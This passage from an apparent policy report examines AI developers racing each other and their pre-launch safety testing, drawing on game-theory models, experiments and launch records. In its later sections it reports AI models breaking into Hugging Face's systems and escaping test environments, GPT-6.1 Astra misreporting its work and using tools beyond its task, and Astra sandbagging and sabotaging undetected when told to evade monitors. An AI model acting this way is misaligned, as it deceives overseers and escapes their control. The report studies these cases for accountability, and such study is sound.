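The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together. With g = 0.5 and a - b = 0.2, profits grow at 20% a year if both race and 10% if both pace. Both firms therefore do better by pacing if the effective hazard is above 10% a year.

### Why firms may race when both would rather not

That comparison shows which future the firms prefer, but they may not reach it. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm can improve on by changing its own. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 - g)a of profit growth, which is more than it would lose if both slowed down, because its rival's capability keeps rising at full speed. Racing forever therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds (1 - g)a. Pacing is an equilibrium when the effective hazard is at least (1 - g)(a - b). Below that level, either firm could race alone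 and earn at least as much as if both had raced.

The table uses g = 0.5, a = 0.3, b = 0.1, a discount rate of 30% a year and a constant hazard above the threshold. The two cutoffs are then 10% and 15% a year.

| Hazard per year | Value of pacing (years of current profit) | Value of racing | Equilibrium from a tie | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5.0 | 5.6 | Racing | 55% |
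| 12% | 5.0 | 4.5 | Racing or pacing | 70% |
| 18% | 5.0 | 3.6 | Pacing | 83% |

At a hazard of 12%, both firms would be better off pacing but can get stuck racing. The range in which this can happen is (1 - g)b wide, so it is wider when a rival's progress hurts more. At 8%, both firms prefer to race even though a disaster within ten years is more likely than not. As in the single-firm illustration, they count only their own profits, not everyone else's losses.

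The leader's choice also depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, both racing and pacing are equilibria and the leader starts with a small lead at the threshold. If the follower will keep racing after it draws level, slowing down until then would reduce the leader's expected profit by about 1.5%, so the leader races. If the follower will join it in pacing, the leader does better to slow down and let it catch up.

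Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favor pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as development.

### Hidden capabilities

Developers often have stronger models in-house than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model as a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. A capability becomes visible to the rival, earns money and causes danger only once the firm deploys it. Pacing depends on the threat of a permanent race. Each firm keeps to speed g as long as the other appears to, and races forever once it sees that the other has not.

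With a lag of L years, a firm can race for L years before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 - g)L. The rival cannot remove that lead by racing in response, because neither firm can go faster than full speed. In the example with a 12% hazard, firms can sustain pacing if the lag is no longer than about 2.4 years. If the hazard is 10.5%, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is about six months. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when firms only slightly prefer pacing. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing whatever the lag.

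*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, has a similar result for firms that stop for good. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay and has little reason to continue once it knows. If the delay is short on average, a firm gains very little by holding out for its rival to stop first. Fast monitoring therefore limits how far the two firms push the technology.

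In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, information usually made the race more dangerous. Their teams choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can respond only by taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other repeatedly, so they are deterred from speeding up by the prospect that rivals will see it. Their model is more realistic for AI developers, who release many models, but only if developers can judge one another's unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as the testing organization METR, could shorten the lag.

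They also assume that an undeployed model can do no harm. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test, so a developer that keeps a model secret can be hiding a danger as well as its lead over rivals.

### What drives the racing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. According to *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (2026), a University of Illinois announcement of a talk on the work, the chance of catastrophe depends on how the winner balanced speed against safety, and a catastrophe would harm all firms.

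Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the firms favor speed more and makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda says they do this because "other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms.

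Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure why developers race. In the model, three identical developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all three stand to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize.

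In the main scenario, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximize the developers' combined payoff would extend it to 69 months and cut that chance to 6%. Developers move faster than this rule would have them move for two reasons. First, arriving a month earlier raises a developer's expected payoff by about 2.75%, of which 2.5 percentage points come from better odds of winning the prize and 0.25 from getting the money sooner. Second, a month's delay by one developer removes only a third as much danger as a month's delay by all three. A developer therefore slows down only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the total hazard by more than three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, whereas the common rule requires a reduction of only 0.25%.

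If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If the prize stayed but each developer took full account of the danger its own research added, the chance would fall to 33%. The contest therefore adds more risk in this scenario than developers ignoring part of the danger. In a milder scenario, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, ignoring part of the danger matters slightly more on average. The relative size of the two effects depends partly on Gan's assumption that racing developers spend half of their computing power on research, because Gan set the strength of the contest to match it.

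Gan compares identical developers, but the formula for the odds also allows a rough comparison of leaders and followers. Suppose one developer is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other. Gaining one more month of speed then improves a developer's odds by an amount worth about 2.1% of the expected payoff for the leader and 2.3% for each follower, compared with 2.5% when all three are level. In this model, the contest puts slightly more pressure on followers than on the leader, but how close the race is matters more than who is ahead.

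UChicago Harris reports that, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too. Gan finds that this response is limited. If one of the three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57%, which achieves about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If the prize were smaller, rivals could respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

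### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Choosing Safe earned a player 1 against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one. Choosing Unsafe earned 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine rounds.

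The player who had gone further won 100, and tied players shared it. But winners and tied players, unlike players who finished second, risked losing everything they had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers later added the 10% group. Their test statistics suggest that this group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, although one caption describes the opposite.

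The paper's main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, so they can suggest explanations but not confirm them. The clearest finding is that people responded to their rival's last move. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. People also often copy the other player's last move in other repeated games.

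The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After choosing Unsafe, however, players were estimated to be more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. In the simpler version that ignores the two players' combined previous choices, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant.

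*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points on average. Unsafe moves a player forward faster, so players who often choose it tend to end up in front, and the difference does not show that leading makes people reckless. For the same reason, a developer that leads an actual race may be ahead partly because it took more risks earlier.

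The rules may explain part of the behavior of people who were behind. Only winners and tied players could lose their earnings, so a player who expected to finish second could choose Unsafe at no risk. If the rival chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds, always choosing Safe earns 5.4. Matching the rival leads to a tie and earns about 27 on average under the 60% cap, but only 7 under the 90% cap. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe in the other eight rounds finishes second and keeps 16.6. The best response is therefore to choose Unsafe in all nine rounds under the 60% cap and in eight under the 90% cap. This small difference may be one reason why the higher cap had no visible effect. Unlike these players, a company that comes second with a dangerous product can still face lawsuits and recalls.

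Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so the results can show how people behave in a race, but not how much more careful they would have been without a rival.

### Language models playing the race

Pham and colleagues had AI language models play the same game, and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
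| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

Players with similar averages could still behave differently. People's play varied widely, while most of the models repeated a few patterns. Models also responded to different things. Claude Sonnet 5's choices, like people's, depended mostly on the rival's last move, but GPT-5-nano's depended mostly on how far ahead or behind it was.

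The researchers also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was alone in last place. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading or tied and 50% when alone in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest that this reversal is mechanical, because a model that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position unless the prompt changed its behavior. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew.

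The prompt affected the models' choices far more than their position in the race did. In the seven models tested on a range of descriptions, changing the description from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a comprehension test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The results are weak evidence of how company managers would behave, and a simulation that uses language models in place of managers could produce almost any result, depending on how its designer describes the managers.

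### Development, testing and release

These races combine three decisions that an AI developer can make separately: how fast to build a model, how long to test it and when to release it. A follower can build at full speed and still test the finished model thoroughly, and a leader can pause development of its next model while rushing the release of its current one. When the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model races, it builds quickly, but the model doesn't show whether the follower also tests less before launch.

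A firm that spends more on safety may also change how fast it develops models. Gan examined a case in which all three developers had to use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%. They would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, using all their remaining computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If a common rule also covered research, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4%. The safety work Gan considered is research that makes all later models safer, so the result applies only loosely to tests of one finished model. Still, it suggests that safer models could encourage developers to build the next ones faster.

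Longer tests could also make pacing harder to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this happens when more time passes between building a capability and revealing it, and testing before launch adds to that time if the developer keeps the AI model secret meanwhile. A developer could avoid the problem by telling its rivals, or an evaluator they trust, what it is testing.

These models also assume a shared disaster, which limits where they apply. Firms hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's race because either firm's mistake would ruin both. That may be true of a catastrophe but not of a jailbreak or a run of false answers, after which customers may move to the rival. For these ordinary failures, the single-firm formula, in which each firm loses only from its own failures, is a better guide, and a follower's testing matters as much as the leader's.

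Even for severe harms, a follower may add danger long before it catches up. Suppose the leader's model could help somebody attack a computer network but has safeguards that make it refuse. A rival's slightly weaker model without those safeguards would give the attacker most of the same help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that second release adds no danger because the danger depends only on the most capable AI system.

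## What AI developers have done before launches

Race models depend on assumptions about how developers weigh speed against safety. Outsiders can test those assumptions against actual launches, but they see only the date a tester received the model, the public release date, and the system card. They usually have to infer how much risk remained at launch.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" to evaluate new models. OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, and testers found some worrying capabilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model that was about to launch. TechBriefly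 attributes the hurry to competition, including from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's.

Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also told the *Financial Times* that automated tests had made its evaluations faster.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023, when no rival had a model as good. By the time of o3, several rivals were close. The two launches show the same company under weak and strong competition, which is the comparison the residual-risk definition requires. But they are only two launches, and much else had changed. For example, GPT-4's testers were still working out how to test such a model, which o3's testers did not have to do again.

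The two-month delay in finding some of GPT-4's capabilities is harder to dismiss, because a tester with one week will miss a problem that takes two months to find, unless somebody already knows where to look.

Different testers can get very different amounts of time with the same model. METR, which measures how well models work alone on long tasks, had about three weeks to test o3, which it described as a relatively short time. For GPT-5, launched in August 2025, it had about four weeks and could also read the model's reasoning. Competition had not eased in the four months between the launches, so OpenAI did not simply give testers less time as its rivals got closer.

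Apollo Research received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve days before the launch in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo could learn little from its good behavior. New experiments might have solved this problem, but they would have taken considerable time. Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic launched the model without one. More time could have produced evidence that nobody had, though Anthropic's own staff had also tested the model.

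Axios reported that by July 2026, some testers were complaining that their access had been cut from weeks to days, and researchers often shared one connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. They could therefore get much less than a week of testing done in a week of access.

The o3 case is probably the best evidence of corner-cutting by a leading developer, because the testers complained before the launch and had seen the company's earlier practice. However, they complained about time and thoroughness, and the account includes no example of a dangerous fault in o3 that longer testing would have caught.

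### Late and missing system cards

System cards are easier to check than testing windows because anyone can see when a developer publishes one.

| Product | Launch | System card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | About three weeks |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks |
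| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Six weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Same day |

The companies gave reasons for some of these gaps. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and said it had already tested the model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need its own card because it was not a frontier model. That is reasonable if GPT-4.1 added no dangerous abilities beyond those of models already on sale, but without a card outsiders had to trust OpenAI on this.

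A developer that publishes no model card may still have run safety tests. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, although it had not published the results. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and published safety results in *Nature* that September. It may have run some of those tests before the launch or all of them afterward.

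Late model cards remove a check on the developer while the model is selling fastest. If a model loses market share at the average rate for frontier models on OpenRouter, and the market doesn't grow, it makes about a third of its lifetime sales in its first six weeks. A customer who wanted to read Grok 4's card before choosing the model would have had to wait all six weeks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both came from companies that had been behind, and each topped at least one widely used ranking when it was released. A company that has just overtaken its rivals may have the most to gain from launching immediately, since it does not know how long it will stay ahead. But OpenAI, which was better established, also launched one product with a late card and another with none, so the late cards are weak evidence about followers. They show that companies prioritized launching over paperwork, but only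 the companies know what testing they did before launch.

### Do followers test less than leaders?

The broadest comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The most relevant grade here is "risk assessment", which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, experiments on whether a model helps people do harm, outside testing before release, independent review of the results, and rewards for people who report faults.

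| Company | Overall score (A+ is 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

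A company's position in the capability race roughly predicts its grade. The three companies that have usually led in capability average 2.3, and the other six average 0.8. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the top performers were already widening the gap in the previous edition.

It is less certain whether this predicts testing. The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on what companies publish and acknowledges that it has difficulty distinguishing poor disclosure from poor practice. It also sent the nine companies a survey, which four did not answer. Failing to answer does not alone explain the low grades, since Z.ai answered and got an F for risk assessment, while xAI did not answer and got a D-.

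The graders may also share a view of what good practice looks like. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of them are prominent advocates of strong action on AI risk. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That objection is fair for products built on such a model, but weaker when a user wants to do harm and would leave the controls off.

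Chinese regulators can require a security assessment before a public launch and set rules on what a model must refuse, and penalties can reach 5% of turnover. But according to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule explicitly covers the extreme risks that make up much of the index. A Chinese follower might therefore do a lot of compulsory testing and still score badly.

Money is another likely reason for the gap. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a single unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, a cyber test built on 20 such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Moonshot, which turned away new subscribers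 because it lacked computing power, might have had to turn away more to run similar monitoring. Under the residual-risk definition, a poor developer that tests less than a rich one has not necessarily cut corners, because it might have tested just as little without rivals, but its users still face the extra risk.

Changes within a company are more informative than differences between companies, because a company's country and business model usually stay the same. Between the last two editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth without taking the lead in capability, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. If a bad result cannot stop a launch, a longer testing window would achieve little. The index does not show whether competition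 caused xAI's decline.

The index has no grade for Moonshot, and the company's warning about Kimi K3 is a single disclosure that does not show how much testing the company did.

### Why safe behavior does not measure effort

Some researchers avoid the problem of disclosure by testing the released models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that uses common tricks for getting past refusals. The index is a poor guide to how thoroughly a developer tested its model, because a simple filter could raise the score of a barely tested one.

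Outsiders could also measure how often models cheat on their tasks, but a low rate may not mean that the developer tested the model much. One developer may train a model well and barely test it, while another may test for months, find the cheating and launch anyway. Developers can train a model on the kinds of scenarios outsiders use, which improves its score more than its behavior elsewhere. Even a model that never cheats may have other faults, such as helping somebody plan an attack.

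The Future of Life Institute's grades for risk assessment did not always match its grades for current harms, which cover safety benchmarks, resistance to attack and known incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud failed on risk assessment but each got a C- for current harms. Meta did better than both on risk assessment but worse on current harms.

Outcome scores would be better evidence of corner-cutting if researchers knew what the developer had found before launch. If a tester finds that a released model cheats half the time, the developer may have measured the same rate and accepted the risk, or it may not have found that rate because its tests were bad or it stopped testing too soon.

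### OpenAI slows down

The record also includes launches that a leading developer delayed or cancelled. OpenAI did both in the summer and autumn of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face's systems during a test; OpenAI later pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that its coming model, Astra, has "critical" cyber capabilities |
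| 14 August | Anthropic says it does not need to pause if it follows its own safeguards |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes the training pause and says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | OpenAI discloses another escape from a test environment and pauses training again |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

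OpenAI's safety framework is its published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It rates a model's cyber abilities as critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a broad goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules, and expanding its tests of the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

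An OpenAI spokesperson said the delay lasted "a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI never announced the original release date, but the launch came just under four weeks after the first warning. By the earlier estimates from OpenRouter's data, a four-week delay would cost a typical frontier model 8 to 24% of its lifetime revenue.

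When OpenAI slowed down, its best public model was a close follower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had taken first place on Artificial Analysis's capability index in July. This case does not fit the simple claim that followers hurry and leaders take their time. OpenAI did have reason to think that Astra would put it back in front, so it had more to lose by waiting.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) indicates what the extra time achieved by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, which tempted the models to attack nearby security systems when a task was too hard. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

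These are large improvements, but the delay does not account for all of them, because OpenAI had been working on Astra's alignment (its tendency to do what people intend) for much longer. A refusal rate of 91.5% also does not make the model safe on its own. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds filters, monitors risky accounts and limits the most advanced cyber functions to approved users.

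OpenAI also launched Astra with an unsolved problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When researchers told Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI notes that it had instructed the model to hide in these tests, and that Astra otherwise breaks rules less often than Sol.

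By the residual-risk definition, the delay is evidence that OpenAI did not cut corners on cyber safeguards, because it found a higher risk than it had expected and spent time reducing that risk. It is less clear whether OpenAI cut corners on monitoring, because nobody outside the company knows whether it would have waited for a fix if it had no rivals.

The company had reasons to wait besides concern for the public. Its framework required stronger safeguards at the critical level, and the Hugging Face breach had just made another failure more damaging to the company. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. All of this raised L, the earlier illustration's term for the firm's own loss from a failure. The case supports the view that a firm under competitive pressure will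 still test for longer when it would lose enough from a failure.

OpenAI's rivals did not pause when it did. Anthropic argued that its existing safeguards already prevented the behavior that had made OpenAI pause, and it did not announce a delay of its own until November. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models the week Astra came out, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The timing shows that OpenAI's pause did not persuade them to hold back, but not that they took advantage of it, since they had probably planned these updates before August.

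### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

The cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due out in October and was meant to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) draws on a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. It reports that in internal tests, the model did not follow instructions closely enough and used outside tools and services beyond its task without asking. The model also misled people more often about what it had and had not done. *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision the day before its annual developer conference.

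This is the clearest recorded case of a test changing a launch. OpenAI gave up the release even though it had a finished or nearly finished product, a launch date and competitors with strong models. It would not have done so if it had treated testing as a formality.

OpenAI, however, had other new models to sell when it cancelled GPT-6.1. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI had released two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Some of GPT-6.1's customers would only have moved from those models, so cancelling it lost OpenAI less business. A developer with nothing else to sell would have found the same decision much harder. Customers would also notice GPT-6.1's faults, since businesses do not want an assistant that misreports its work. Commercial caution and public safety were therefore both reasons to cancel. Commercial caution might not be a reason to cancel a model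 that worked perfectly for its users but helped a few of them build weapons.

Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions, and warned that training a model to do better on the test that revealed a problem may not remove the problem's cause.

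Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's capability index in late October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Barez's warning is relevant to that release. To learn whether OpenAI had removed the cause of GPT-6.1's faults, outsiders would have to run their own tests, not OpenAI's, on both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI had delayed a launch for safety before, in July 2025, when it postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight model in years, to run more tests. The company explained that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. It released the model in early August. OpenAI was behind DeepSeek and Alibaba in open-weight models, so this is another case of a follower that waited. However, Moonshot released a strong open-weight model,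 Kimi K2, on the day OpenAI announced the delay, and outsiders cannot rule out that OpenAI also wanted time to match it.

OpenAI accounts for nearly all publicly known launch delays, but it has also drawn the worst complaints about short testing windows. It may have become more careful after the Hugging Face breach. Or other companies may delay launches without announcing it, in which case the public record understates how often testing changes a release date.

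### Other reasons for shorter tests

A firm may also test for less time because testing has become faster. OpenAI gave this reason in 2025, and it is partly convincing, since computers can run thousands of attacks in parallel. But cutting testing from six months to one week is a reduction of about 96%. Tests would have to remove risk about 100 times as fast for an unhurried firm in the earlier illustration to cut its testing by the same proportion, from 5.4 weeks to a day and a half. An automated search may be able to speed up that much, but the work that people have to do cannot. The typical reduction was probably smaller, because six months is the longest reported testing period and one week is among the shortest.

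Smaller steps between versions could explain much more. If a new model started with a risk of 7% instead of 30%, the same unhurried firm would test for only about a day and a half, even with its old tests. Developers now release several versions a year, and many differ little from the last. This is a good defense of a short test for an update such as GPT-4.1, if the update really is minor.

GPT-6.1 Astra was numbered like a small revision of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had called its best aligned model yet, but testers found that the new version was more deceptive and went beyond its instructions. OpenAI would have missed both problems if it had relied on GPT-6 Astra's results. A developer therefore needs to run at least a quick test on every version before it can know that a longer test is unnecessary.

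Staged access moves some testing past the official launch date. OpenAI first limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group that included the US government and companies that protect important systems, and planned to widen access after seeing how the group used the model. If the first stage lasts long enough, staged access limits the damage from a hidden fault while users look for it. It helps less when a model exceeds its instructions, because even a trusted user may not notice in time.

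Developers may also test earlier, which would shorten the testing period just before launch without reducing the total amount of testing. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use a model like Astra. But there is only weak evidence that developers as a group have moved their tests earlier. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that models inside the companies often had not had much safety testing, and that published evaluations might not reflect how the companies used the models.

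None of these explanations accounts well for testers' complaints that they could not finish. If automation or smaller steps had reduced the work, testers given a week should have had time to spare. Models have become harder to test because they score too high on old benchmarks and increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo had twelve days with Claude Opus 4.6, which might have been enough for an earlier model.

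### What data would settle the question

The most useful record would show, for every release, when the developer finished training, which version each tester had and for how long, what the testers found, what the developer fixed, which problems remained on launch day, and whether any result changed the launch date. Developers already have this information. Publishing it some months after each launch would reveal little that rivals could still use.

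Even with complete records, researchers would need years of launches to tell whether testing differs when a developer has a close rival. By a standard rule of thumb, they would need about 16 launches with a close rival and 16 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in testing of one standard deviation, which is about the usual variation between launches. At about eleven frontier releases a year, that would take roughly three years. Detecting a difference half as large would take more than eleven years.

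Comparing developers' test plans with the tests they actually ran would give answers sooner. A developer could file its plan with an outside body before testing begins. If a rival then launched unexpectedly and the developer dropped the last two weeks of tests, its new model would be no safer than it had been the day before, so neither smaller steps between models nor better testing tools could explain the cut. Kao used the timing of rival drug approvals in a similar way to study the reporting of trials. For past launches, minutes of launch meetings could be used instead, and these may come out in lawsuits.

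Somebody also has to measure the risk that remains. An outside team could attack every released model for the same number of hours, then ask the developer which of the serious faults it already knew about. The UK AI Security Institute is one candidate, since its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of advanced models going back to November 2023. Counting the known and missed faults separately would show how much risk the developer had chosen to accept and how much its tests had left undiscovered. Researchers could then check whether either number rises when a rival is close.

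## Rules and agreements that change the incentive to release early

In the earlier illustration, a firm's testing time depends heavily on the value it loses with each week of delay (d) and on its own loss from a failure (L). An agreement among rivals lowers d, liability raises L, and a compulsory test takes the decision away from the firm. Developers have also made their own promises, some of which depend on what their rivals do.

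### Safety frameworks with exceptions for competitors

A safety framework could remove much of the pressure to hurry by committing a developer to certain safeguards whatever its rivals do. But under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share evidence that it is more protective.

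The clause is based on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with other products. If anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm than it did before.

Restricting access to a model can still prevent some misuse after a rival releases a similar one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long different groups take to find a substitute for a model they cannot use. If a group finds one at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is exp(-λ·t). Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95, so 39% of them would still lack a substitute after a year. People who would misuse the chatbot they already have, but would not look for another, have a λ near zero, so safeguards against them keep most of their value even after a careless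 rival's launch.

Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The clause helps followers more than leaders, because the developer of the most capable model has no comparable release to cite. OpenAI must still stay more protective than the rival, which keeps safeguards from collapsing completely. But if every developer adopted the same rule, the least careful one would set the level of protection for all of them. Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach.

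Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In February 2026 the company loosened this rule by replacing it with two lists: steps it plans to take regardless of its rivals, and steps the whole industry should take, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

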